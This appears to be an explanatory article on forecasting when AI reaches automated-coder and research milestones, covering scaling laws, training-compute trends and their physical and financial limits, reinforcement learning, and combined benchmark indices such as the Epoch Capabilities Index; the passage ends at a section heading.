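# Scaling-law forecasts of when AI systems reach human-level coding and research ability

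## What is being forecast and the scaling laws behind it

Forecasters try to predict when AI will reach a stated level of ability by extending measured trends in the computing power and data used to train AI systems, the efficiency of training methods, and the scores that trained systems earn on tests. The result is a date or, more often, a range of dates with probabilities attached. Scaling laws link some of these trends. They are fitted formulas for how a language model's prediction error falls as its developers make it bigger and train it on more text.

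Much of the recent forecasting is about when AI will be able to do the work of an AI company, first coding and later research. The interest is partly practical, since an AI that could do this work might speed up all later AI progress.

### The milestones

The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates when AI will reach these milestones and defines them precisely enough to debate. An Automated Coder (AC) is an AI good enough at coding that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group's thought experiment imagines a present-day company that has no human programmers and lets the AI use 5% of its computing power. The AI is an AC if the work goes as fast as it would with human programmers and no AI. An AI that writes nearly all of a company's code can still fall short if engineers have to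 tell it what to build and catch its mistakes.

A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) has to pass the coding test and also replace the researchers. This requires "research taste", the skill of choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from their results. A SAR's research taste must be as good as that of an all-human research staff in which everyone is as skilled as the company's best researcher. The broader milestone, Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), is an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group's test is whether the AI could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare.

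Older forecasts often tried to predict when "transformative AI" would arrive. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors defined this as AI with an effect on the world at least as large as the Industrial Revolution's, and estimated the computing power it would need by comparison with the brain. By that definition, the arrival date depends on how firms and governments adopt the technology as well as on what it can do.

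Each of these milestones needs its own forecast. Suppose a company's AI replaces all its programmers but picks experiments no better than the company's average researcher. The AC date has passed but the SAR date has not, and coding data can't show how long the gap will last. Survey answers show how large such gaps can be. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), cites a large survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Definitions don't explain all the disagreement, since Sarma and colleagues add that people with similar training still reach very different conclusions from the same data.

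### Training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations) that go into training a model. For a language model, a simple approximation gives it:

C ≈ 6ND

Here N is the number of parameters, the model's adjustable numbers, and D is the number of tokens, the word fragments it trains on. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) explains the factor of six. To process one token, the model multiplies by each parameter once and adds the result to a running sum, which takes 2N operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many operations, another 4N. The approximation leaves out some of the computation that relates tokens to one another, which is a small share of the total for large models. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens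 therefore takes 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.4 × 10¹²), or about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP.

### The scaling laws of 2020 and 2022

Language models train by predicting the next token. Pretraining loss measures how badly they predict text they have not seen, so lower is better. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next.

Kaplan and colleagues trained models ranging from under a thousand to 1.5 billion parameters and found that loss fell along smooth power laws. With enough data, doubling the parameters cut the loss by about 5%. When they allocated compute C optimally, loss fell roughly as C^−0.05, so ten times more compute cut it by about 11%. Varying the network's ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 had only a slight effect on loss, which is part of why forecasters felt justified in using totals such as parameters and compute and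 ignoring design details.

The paper also recommended spending most of a growing compute budget on model size, because the best N grew as C^0.73 and the best D only as C^0.27. Developers followed this advice. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, yet each was trained on about 300 billion tokens.

Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* and concluded instead that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. With ten times more compute, each should grow about 3.2 times. To check this, they used Gopher's compute budget to train Chinchilla, a model a quarter of Gopher's size, on more than four times the data. Chinchilla beat Gopher on nearly every test they tried, and its ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter became the field's rule of thumb.

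Their formula for the loss is the one that forecasters still quote:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is not fully predictable. A/N^α is the loss added by having a finite number of parameters, N, and B/D^β is the loss added by training on a finite amount of data, D. The constants A and B set how large these two terms are, while the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. Because the exponents are fairly close, shrinking both terms together lowers the loss with the least compute.

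A worked example needs numbers for the constants. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, refitted the formula and got E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. Starting from Chinchilla and splitting each tenfold increase in compute evenly between size and data gives:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens | A/N^α | B/D^β | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
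| 5.9 × 10²³ | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.0815 | 0.0752 | 1.9739 |
| 5.9 × 10²⁴ | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 0.0546 | 0.0493 | 1.9211 |
| 5.9 × 10²⁵ | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.0366 | 0.0324 | 1.8862 |

The first tenfold increase removes a third of the loss that can be removed, but only 2.7% of the total loss. The typical (geometric mean) probability that the model gives to the right token rises from 13.9% to 14.6%. The next tenfold increase lowers the loss by less. Kaplan's formula has no floor E, so it would have predicted an 11% fall each time. Kaplan and colleagues knew that the curve had to flatten somewhere, but saw no sign of flattening in the range they studied.

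### What later refits changed

Later researchers have corrected both papers. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) attributes the disagreement between them mainly to how parameters were counted. Kaplan's team left out the parameters that store the vocabulary, which are a large share of a small model but a negligible share of a big one. When Pearce and Song dropped those parameters from Chinchilla's formula and looked only at small models, they got an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78, close to Kaplan's 0.73.

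Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reached a similar result by retraining models. They began with Kaplan's set-up, which gave an exponent of 0.84 on one of their datasets. Counting the compute used by the model's last layer lowered it to 0.71. Shortening the warm-up period, in which training starts with small adjustments, lowered it to 0.60, and tuning the optimiser separately for each model size lowered it to 0.50, which is Chinchilla's figure. The schedule for slowing the adjustments down later in training made little difference, although Hoffmann's team had suspected that it caused the discrepancy.

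Chinchilla's own fit was also flawed. Besiroglu and colleagues read 240 data points off one of its charts and found that the published constants did not fit them. The fitting program had stopped too early, and the paper had rounded the constants enough to make the predictions less accurate. Its error bars were so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs. The published constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, whereas the refit gives about 20, which matches the ratio Hoffmann's team had used. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) then found that some of the models' parameter counts were ambiguous by up to 15%, but that the 20-to-1 ratio still held.

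The most recent criticism concerns a shortcut many laboratories use, in which they fix a compute budget, train models of several sizes, fit a parabola to the losses and take its lowest point as the best size. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the true curve is not a parabola and that the error grows when the tested sizes sit to one side of the optimum. On data from Meta's Llama 3, the shortcut overestimates the best number of training tokens by about 60%, but this wastes only 6.5% of the training compute because loss changes slowly near the optimum.

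The refits matter more to a forecaster for estimating how much improvement is left than for deciding how to split a compute budget. At Chinchilla's scale, Hoffmann's original constants put the loss about 0.23 above the floor, and the refitted ones put it 0.16 above. Ten times more compute then lowers the loss by 0.067 with the original constants and by 0.053 with the refitted ones. Both curves describe the same experiments, but they diverge when extrapolated.

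### Loss is not useful work

Scaling laws predict a model's loss, but a forecast about coding also needs a relation between loss and what the model can do. This second relation is much less certain.

By the refitted formula, Chinchilla's loss was only about 0.026 below Gopher's, but it scored 67.6% on MMLU, a test of exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0%. The scaling law gave no way to predict the size of that gain. A group of 73 forecasters had earlier predicted a best score of 63.4% for June 2023, which Chinchilla passed more than a year early.

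Researchers have tried to fit the missing relation directly. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024) first predicts a model's loss on a task, then converts that loss into accuracy with an S-shaped curve. Accuracy starts at chance for weak models, rises steeply as models improve, and levels off near 100% for strong ones. The curve's position and steepness differ from task to task, so researchers must fit it separately for each one. This makes it hard to forecast performance on a task that no model can yet do, because there are no data points on the rising part of the curve.

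*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) pooled existing data and found that task performance closely followed a simple linear scaling law in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to the experiment could completely change the trend. Part of the problem is that right-or-wrong scoring hides gradual improvement. However, *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports work in which loss tracked capability well across changes in model size and design, as long as the training data stayed the same. AI companies do change their data, and they now add training stages after pretraining that pretraining loss does not capture.

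All of this concerns results on test questions. The scaling-law papers contain no formula for translating those results into performance on a company's daily engineering work.

### Effective compute

As a measure of input, training compute also leaves out improvements in methods, which let the same number of operations achieve more than before. Forecasters account for this with effective compute, which Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines as training compute multiplied by the gain in compute efficiency. If a new method reaches the old result with half the operations, effective compute doubles for the same training compute. Chinchilla's better balance of model size and data gave about this gain. By the refitted formula, a model with that balance could have matched Gopher's loss with roughly half of Gopher's compute.

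Growth in training compute and growth in algorithmic efficiency multiply. If training compute grows 4x a year and algorithmic progress makes training 3x more efficient each year, effective compute grows 4 × 3 = 12x a year, or 144x over two years. These are realistic round numbers. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) multiply 1.5x a year from better hardware, 2.5x from higher spending and 3x from better algorithms to get 11.25x, which they round down to 10x.

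Exponential growth is often easier to grasp as a doubling time. A quantity that grows g-fold a year doubles every 12 × ln 2 / ln g months, so growth of 4x a year means doubling every 6 months, and 12x a year means doubling about every 3.3 months. At 12x a year, the 6.5% of compute that Czech and colleagues found was wasted equals about ten days of growth.

Effective compute is less well defined than a count of operations, because how much less compute a new method needs to match an old one may depend on the test used to compare them. The AI Futures Project made this point in an August 2026 update to its model, and added that treating training compute as a single number that determines capability "seems increasingly fraught".

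### From inputs to a date

Forecasts of this family differ in their details but go through the same steps:

1. Project the inputs, which are at least training compute and algorithmic efficiency, and in fuller models also researchers and the compute for their experiments.
2. Convert the inputs into capability, whether that means loss, a benchmark score or the length of task an AI can finish.
3. Choose the level of capability that counts as the milestone.
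4. Read off the date at which the projected curve crosses that level.

Genewein and colleagues consider compute tractable to project, since it has grown steadily for a decade or more, and say the hard part is converting it into capability. Scaling laws don't determine how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs, and the forecast date depends on that number. Suppose it needs 1,000 times as much as today's best model. If effective compute grows 12x a year, the Automated Coder arrives in 2.8 years. If it needs a million times as much, it arrives in 5.6 years, or in 10 if algorithmic progress stops and only the 4x a year from compute remains. At 12x a year, each extra factor of ten in the requirement adds about eleven months.

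Forecasters have to set that requirement using some other measurement. The 2025 version of the AI Futures Model used the time horizon, the length of task (in human expert time) that an AI is predicted to complete with a stated probability. The August 2026 version can also use how much AI speeds up programmers, or AI companies' revenue. The choice affects the forecast. METR measures time horizons, and its *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises the AI Futures Model for depending on one parameter, which governs whether each further doubling of the time horizon takes less effective compute than the last. Changing that parameter alone could move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

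## How fast compute and data are growing and what could limit them

To project training compute, forecasters need to know how much past models used, but most leading AI companies no longer publish this, so outsiders estimate it. If they know a model's number of parameters (N) and the number of tokens it was trained on (D), they estimate its training compute in floating-point operations as C ≈ 6ND. If they know the hardware, they multiply the number of chips by the length of the run, the peak speed of each chip and the share of that speed the chips reach in practice (utilisation).

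Meta disclosed enough about its Llama 3.1 405B model to try both methods. The model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) reports that the training run used 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 72 days. At a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each, those chips would have done 10²⁶ FLOP, so the two methods agree if utilisation was about 37%.

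When a company keeps all these numbers private, outsiders estimate them from the model's price, the chips that run it and the company's likely profit margin. Many large models now use only some of their parameters for each token, and N in the formula counts only these active ones. Vladimir Nesov, who makes such estimates on the forum LessWrong, had assumed 650 billion active parameters for Anthropic's Opus 4 models and 120 training tokens per active parameter, which gives 3.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP. In a December 2026 reply in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), he said 450 billion and 60 were more likely, which gives 7.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about a quarter as much.

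### The measured trend

Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* fitted growth rates to hundreds of such estimates up to May 2024. "Notable" models are those that were highly cited, set records, made history or had many users.

| Models | Period | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 2010 to 2024 | 4.1x | 3.7x to 4.6x |
| Ten largest at the time of release | 2010 to 2024 | 5.3x | 4.9x to 5.7x |
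| Ten largest at the time of release | after 2018 | 4.2x | 3.6x to 4.9x |
| Ten largest language models | after mid-2020 | 5.0x | 3.1x to 7.3x |

The slowdown around 2018 depends on whether the analysis includes AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two systems that learned the board game Go and used far more compute than anything else of their time. If it does, growth after 2018 falls to 3.3x a year. GPT-3 took 3 × 10²³ FLOP in May 2020. Growth of 4x to 5x a year implies 1 to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP by March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, falls within that range.

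Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) gives the latest figure for growth in training compute, 5x a year since 2020, or a doubling every 5.2 months. The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Growth of 4x a year from GPT-3 would have reached 3.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP by Grok 4's release in July 2025, and growth of 5x would have reached 1.1 × 10²⁷. After five years, growth of 5x a year gives about three times as much compute as growth of 4x.

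### What Anthropic disclosed in December 2026

Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 scaling-law paper and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that public estimates had typically been too high. According to backslashN, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish then clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning after pretraining.

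Extending the published trend from GPT-3 to December 2026 puts the largest training run at between 2.5 × 10²⁷ and 10²⁸ FLOP, or 25 to 100 times Kaplan's figure. If the Claude models trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP were the largest in the world, training compute would have grown at most fivefold since GPT-4, or about 1.6x a year.

That comparison exaggerates the gap, because the trend follows the largest models and Kaplan was describing most of one company's models. Nesov points out that Anthropic's biggest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more compute, and considers 3 × 10²⁶ possible for the first version of Fable. Even that would be only an eighth of the trend's lower value.

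The record up to 2024 is still fairly reliable. Evidence for the trend since then was already weak: Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) says in a note that it has limited data on closed frontier models after early 2025. The most capable model now probably doesn't come from the largest training run, so a forecaster who uses the largest run to predict the most capable model's compute will overestimate it. This error partly cancels out in a forecast of effective compute. If a model reached its known ability with a third of the compute that people assumed, its training methods must have been three times as efficient as they assumed. But more of the future growth then has to come from better methods, which companies can't simply buy from a supplier.

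### Where the growth comes from

Training compute grows as developers spend more and as each dollar buys more compute. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of frontier training runs grows 3.5x per year and chip performance per dollar grows 1.49x per year. Multiplying these rates gives growth in training compute of about 5.2x per year. Performance per dollar barely improved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

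The spending figure already includes longer runs, since a company that trains for longer pays for more hours on each chip. Epoch AI found that runs had lengthened by about 20% a year since 2010. Annual growth of 5x in training compute is therefore 1.2x from longer runs multiplied by 4.2x from more chips, faster chips and better use of them. The growth from longer runs will probably end early. Llama 3.1 took 72 days to train and GPT-4 perhaps 100, and a company that trained for more than a year would finish with a model built on outdated methods.

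Companies' total spending on compute has also grown quickly, though much of it pays for things other than training. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (Josh You, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. OpenAI's spending is growing 3x a year.

### Power and chips

The 2024 report examined whether training compute could keep growing 4x a year until 2030, when it would reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, and estimated the largest training run that each physical limit would allow.

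| Limit | Supply available to one run by 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across many sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Communication delays | | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Epoch AI expected power to run short first. Llama 3.1's chips needed 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would use 5,000 times as much compute, but Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient, a more compact number format to halve the power again, and runs to last three times as long. Together these would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 6 gigawatts. In a white paper written with EPRI, an electricity research institute, Epoch AI gives a range of 4 to 16 gigawatts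 for the largest runs in 2030.

So far companies have kept up. OpenAI's data centres grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 1.9 in 2025, and Epoch AI reports that the company expects at least 10 gigawatts in 2027. However, only part of that power will go to training. Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* estimates that AI's electricity use divides about equally among training, experiments and running finished models. If OpenAI had 12 gigawatts and split it this way, training would get 4 gigawatts, the bottom of the range for 2030.

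Getting that much power to one place is harder. The largest sites are only now approaching a gigawatt. New ones of that size take about two years to build, and new transmission lines in the United States typically take ten years. Companies can build their own power stations or spread a training run over several sites.

The outlook for chips has improved since 2024. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need almost 20 million H100-equivalents (H100s, or other chips with the same total computing power). If one company could get a fifth of the world's supply, that supply would have to reach 100 million. The main risks in the report were shortages of high-bandwidth memory and of the advanced packaging that joins it to the processor. But by the end of 2025 manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents in total, and the installed stock had tripled in a year. Even if the total only doubles each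 year, it will pass 100 million in 2028. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, twice as many as in the second.

### Money

Investors have lent against future growth. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind a building programme that Anthropic announced when its revenue was under $9 billion a year. For most of the loans, Broadcom or Google would cover part of the losses if the payments stopped. Lenders asked for 8.5% interest on $4.5 billion of debt without that guarantee, while most lenders with it accepted 5.75%.

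Compute growth could slow later because spending is already large and the leading companies can't keep increasing their share of the world's compute. The big cloud companies alone were on course to invest nearly $700 billion in 2026, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). Epoch AI expects all AI investment to approach $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. OpenAI's compute has been growing about 4x a year and the world's about 3x, so the leading companies have been taking a growing share of the total. If the top two had 20% at the start and kept up these rates, they would have about 80% within five years. After that, they could grow only as fast as the whole industry.

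To sustain 4x annual growth from then on, the industry would have to more than double its investment every year, even with better chips. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, investment would exceed $8 trillion in 2030. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI has begun to accelerate economic growth dramatically. The LessWrong essay *Slowdown After 2028* forecasts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029. At that pace, matching the progress of the six years after ChatGPT's release would take another 20 to 25 years.

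I find no comparable deadline in the physical limits.

### Communication delays

Chips that train a model together have to exchange results after each batch of text before they can start the next. Bigger batches mean fewer exchanges, but beyond a certain size the extra text in each batch improves the model only slightly.

Epoch AI considered an extreme case in which data centres all over the United States share a training run over an 11,000-kilometre loop of optical fibre. Each exchange takes 0.11 seconds, so about 240 million fit into 300 days. With 60 million tokens in each batch, the model could train on about 10¹⁶ tokens, enough for a run of 6 × 10³¹ FLOP, which is 300 times the 2030 projection.

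Moving data within a data centre may limit training runs sooner. According to Longterm Wiki's summary of another Epoch AI paper, chips of that generation would spend more time moving data than calculating in runs above about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Larger runs would still be possible but would waste more of the hardware's capacity.

### Human-written text and synthetic data

Pablo Villalobos and colleagues estimated in *Will we run out of data?* (2024) that, on current trends, models would use the whole stock of public human-written text between 2026 and 2032. Epoch AI estimates that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens (with a range of 100 trillion to 3,000 trillion). The largest training sets known in 2024 held about 15 trillion, so data can grow about 30-fold. Under Chinchilla's rule, model size grows in proportion to data, so compute can grow about 900-fold (30 × 30), to about 8 × 10²⁸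 FLOP. That would take about five years if compute grows 4x a year. Images, video and audio might triple the supply of data.

Two later developments change this estimate in opposite directions. Models that activate only some of their parameters seem to need more text per active parameter. At Nesov's 60 tokens per active parameter, 500 trillion tokens are enough for only 2.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a third of what Chinchilla's 20 would allow. But Kaplan's disclosure means that some leading models are further from the limit than people thought. If training compute grows 4x a year, it would take four years to reach 2.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP from 10²⁶, but less than two from the published trend's level in December 2026.

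Synthetic data, meaning text that AI models generate, is the main proposed way around the data limit. Genewein and colleagues suggest that companies may get past a shortage fairly smoothly by training models on their own interactions with simulations and the real world. This works best when a computer can check the result. For example, a company can generate many programs, keep the ones that pass their tests and train on those. So the shortage of text probably matters less for forecasts of coding ability than for forecasts of research taste, which no automatic test can grade.

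Generating synthetic data also takes compute. For a model with N parameters, generating a token takes about 2N operations and training on it takes 6N. If a company keeps one attempt in ten, each token it keeps takes 20N operations to generate and 6N to train on, more than four times the compute needed to train on a token of existing text.

### Where the rest of the compute goes

A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP is small for a company of Anthropic's size. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic had the equivalent of at least a million H100s at the end of 2025. At 40% utilisation, these chips could finish such a run in three days. Most of the company's compute must go to other things, such as running research experiments, training unreleased models and serving models to customers and staff.

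Running models is taking up more and more computing capacity. AI agents, which work through long tasks on their own, generate far more text than a chatbot answering questions. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6x in a year, faster than the 2.6x growth in raw computing capacity, because software and chips became better suited to the work. Demand still seems to be growing faster than supply. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, was recently doubling about every month.

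Training has also changed with the use of reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. RL can improve a model a good deal without any change in pretraining. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's own capability index, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

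AI progress sped up around the time companies turned to reinforcement learning (RL). The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score. The highest score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without this kind of RL training.

### Will the boost from reinforcement learning fade?

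The LessWrong post *METR Time Horizons*, from early 2026, argued that this faster pace was temporary. While RL takes 1% of a model's training budget, a company can do ten times as much for little extra money. Once RL takes half, the company can at most double it within the same budget. After that, RL can grow only about as fast as the budget.

How long the boost lasts depends on two growth rates:

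t = ln(s₁/s₀) / ln(r/g)

Here s₀ is RL's share of the budget at the start, s₁ is its share when the boost ends, r is the yearly growth in RL compute and g is the yearly growth in the whole budget. Suppose RL goes from 1% to 50% of a budget that grows 4x a year. The boost lasts 1.7 years if RL compute grows 40x a year, and 4.3 years if it grows 10x. Companies rarely publish these shares, so the post's prediction of a slowdown in 2026 or 2027 was partly a guess. *Slowdown After 2028* also raises the possibility that RL may mostly bring out abilities a model already gained in pretraining, in which case the gains could end sooner, however much a company spends.

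No slowdown was visible by November 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the ECI, a score that Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe as above the earlier trend for reasoning models. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 154 a year earlier in the data behind Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, so the top score rose 20 points in a year if the two versions of the index are comparable. This is evidence against an early slowdown in AI progress as a whole, but it can't show that RL is still the cause, because pretraining has improved too. Radar Digital reports that METR estimates OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. These gains could be hiding a decline in RL's contribution.

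The argument is right that RL's share of a compute budget can't rise forever, but progress need not return to its old rate, because companies may find more efficient RL methods and can also enlarge the budget. If Anthropic gave a model thirty days of its end-2025 computing capacity instead of three, the model would get ten times the compute without Anthropic buying more chips. At the usual growth rate of 4x a year, a tenfold increase takes about 20 months.

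## Measuring capability by prediction loss and combined benchmark scores

To extrapolate capability, forecasters need a measure that rises steadily for many years. Scores on a single benchmark (a fixed set of test questions or tasks) don't rise this way. When a benchmark is too hard for current models, they all score near the minimum, so the scores barely distinguish good models from bad ones. Scores then climb for a few years until they cluster near the maximum, and companies move on to a harder test.

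The MMLU exam went through this cycle in about five years, as Understanding AI recounts. In 2020, GPT-2 scored 32.4%, not much above the 25% expected from guessing, and the best model, GPT-3, scored 43.9%. GPT-4 reached 86.4% in 2023. A straight line from GPT-3 through GPT-4 would have passed 100% in 2024, but GPT-4o scored 88.7% that year and GPT-4.1 only 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't score much above 93% without cheating, and companies have stopped reporting MMLU scores. Judged by MMLU alone, AI progress would seem to have nearly stopped in 2023.

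### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

A way around this is to join many benchmarks together, so that harder ones take over as easier ones saturate. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, do this with one formula for the score of model m on benchmark b:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

C_m is the model's capability and D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale. The logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope α_b sets how quickly scores rise around that point, and it is steeper when the benchmark's questions are closer to equally hard.

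Suppose four models take two tests, but only two of the models take both. Test A has difficulty 0 and slope 1 by convention.

| Model | Score on test A | Score on test B | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 50% | not tested | 0 |
| X | 73% | 12% | 1 |
| Y | 88% | 50% | 2 |
| Z | not tested | 88% | 3 |

The scores on test A give W, X and Y capabilities of 0, 1 and 2, because σ(0) = 50%, σ(1) = 73% and σ(2) = 88%. Y scored 50% on test B, so B's difficulty equals Y's capability, 2. X scored 12% on B, and σ(−2) = 12%, so α_B × (1 − 2) = −2 and B's slope is 2. Z scored 88% on B, so 2 × (C_Z − 2) = 2 and Z's capability is 3. These values put Z and W on the same scale, although they have no test in common. The formula also predicts that Z would score 95% on test A and W would score 2% on test B, so neither test alone could have measured all four models well.

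Real scores never fit this exactly. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. They used a program to search for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit those scores. They set the scale's zero and unit by giving WinoGrande, a common-sense reasoning test, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. They left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks.

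The fit uses no dates or figures for training compute, so Ho's method still works when companies keep their training compute secret. By contrast, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto used training compute when they introduced observational scaling laws in 2024. They reduced the benchmark scores of about a hundred existing public models to a few underlying capabilities and related these to compute, which let them find a scaling law without training new models. Families of models differed in how efficiently they turned compute into capability, but otherwise followed the same law. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared six forecasting methods. Some predicted a benchmark score directly from compute or release date, and others first predicted an intermediate measure, such as the main component of many benchmark scores.

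### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses the same statistical model, with new data added continuously and the scale converted to more readable numbers. In Epoch AI's table of scores, Claude 3.5 Sonnet has exactly 130 and GPT-5 exactly 150, both without error margins, which suggests these two models fix the scale. Ho and colleagues had put them 0.84 units apart, so one unit on their scale is about 24 ECI points. On a benchmark with WinoGrande's slope, a model that scores around 50% gains about one percentage point for each ECI point.

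On this scale, GPT-4 scored 126 at its release in March 2023, and GPT-5 scored 24 points higher 29 months later. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, cites an Epoch AI estimate that the best score now rises 16.6 points a year. At that rate, a 24-point gain takes about 17 months.

Ho and colleagues had measured slower growth of 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), or about 13 points on the ECI. They extrapolated this to 4.4 units in October 2028, which is about 192 on the ECI. Their trend line is at about 166 in November 2026, but Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174 by then. If growth continues at 16.6 points a year, the best model will reach 192 around the end of 2027, ten months ahead of the trend line. They also estimated from the same data that training methods become about six times as efficient each year.

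Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found no acceleration in an index built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent RL hasn't focused on working under such limits. An acceleration in the ECI could therefore partly reflect which skills companies train and which benchmarks people build.

The index also treats capability as a single number, an assumption that Ho and colleagues concede is false. They kept it because it was simple and the results looked sensible. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the fitted formula explained 81% of the variation. Some of the remaining variation was systematic. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images, while Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench.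 A company that concentrates on code may therefore be closer to automating coding than its ECI suggests.

Measurements are least certain at the top of the scale, where forecasters need them most. When no model does well on a new benchmark, all the scores lie on the flat lower part of the curve, and Ho and colleagues think the fit then overestimates the benchmark's difficulty. GPT-5.2 scored 152 on the ECI, with an interval from 149 to 157. The width of that interval equals almost six months of progress at the current rate.

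The size of a point on the combined scale depends on the choice of a logistic curve. A different curve could rank the models in the same order but space them differently, so a trend that looks straight on one scale might bend on the other. Genewein and colleagues still call this kind of benchmark stitching a sound framework for extrapolation. It is better than using a single test, which can't separate models once they score near its maximum.

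### Anthropic's version

Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's code for internal use and added its own benchmarks. The resulting index, AECI, covers about 300 models, most of them from the public dataset, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them private. Few models have scores on both the public and the private tests, so the link between the two sets is weak and AECI scores aren't directly comparable with ECI scores. The two scores differ by about one point for GPT-4o (127 on AECI, 128 on ECI) and about five points for Claude Fable 5.2 (179.4 on AECI, 174 on ECI).

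AECI lets Anthropic measure models before it releases them. *dprkay's Shortform* (LessWrong, 2026) uses a METR chart in which AECI rises 29 points a year.

### The loss curves that OpenAI and Anthropic published

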